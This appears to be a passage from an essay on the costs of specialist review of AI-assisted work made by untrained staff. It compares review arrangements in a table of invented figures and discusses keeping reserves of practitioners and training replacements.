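Suppose a company's untrained staff use AI to make 1,000 pieces of work a year, of which 20% are faulty. A fault does $100 of harm in 900 of the pieces, such as staff rotas, and $10,000 in the other 100, such as pages that store customers' details. A specialist charges $500 to review a piece and catches 80% of faults. The table uses these invented figures and ignores false alarms and the cost of repairs.

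| Arrangement | Faults caught | Review fees | Remaining harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No specialist review | 0 | $0 | $218,000 | $218,000 |
| Staff make only the low-stakes work | 0 | $0 | $18,000 | $18,000, plus the value of the work not done |
| Specialist reviews all high-stakes work | 16 | $50,000 | $58,000 | $108,000 |
| Outside auditor reviews 100 pieces at random | 16 | $50,000 | $201,000 | $251,000 |
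| Specialist reviews everything | 160 | $500,000 | $44,000 | $544,000 |

Reviewing only the high-stakes work is much cheaper than reviewing everything, and it prevents most of the harm. Restricting staff to low-stakes work is cheaper still if the 100 high-stakes pieces are worth less than $900 each to the company. The random audit catches as many faults as the high-stakes review, but most of them do little harm. The audit is mainly useful as a check on the staff, since a company that finds 16 faults in 100 approved pieces learns that their approval means little.

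Someone also has to decide which work is high-stakes, and an untrained person may think a booking page is harmless. If staff wrongly classify 20 of the 100 high-stakes pieces as low-stakes, the total cost of the high-stakes review rises from $108,000 to $130,000. The company can reduce this risk by asking questions that need no craft skill to answer, such as whether the work stores personal details, handles money or does something irreversible. It can also prevent its AI agents from publishing such work without a specialist's approval.

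Limiting untrained users to work that can be undone helps only if somebody notices what needs undoing. The salon owner can restore yesterday's version of the page, but cannot take back phone numbers that a stranger has copied.

A company that relies on an automatic checker could also keep a reserve of practitioners for when it fails. Gan and Gan calculated the cost of ensuring that at least half of errors could still be detected during any interruption. In their illustration, this requirement added nothing to costs with the two weaker checkers and about 15% with the strongest. With the strongest checker, the reserve would catch few extra errors on ordinary days, so managers might be tempted to cut it.

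A single salon cannot afford a reserve of programmers, but a trade association or an insurer could maintain one for thousands of salons. The association or insurer would also need to train replacements. Margondai and colleagues warn that if AI takes over junior work, organisations will have to deliberately rebuild the route from junior to senior. That would mean paying beginners to practise on work that an AI could do more cheaply.
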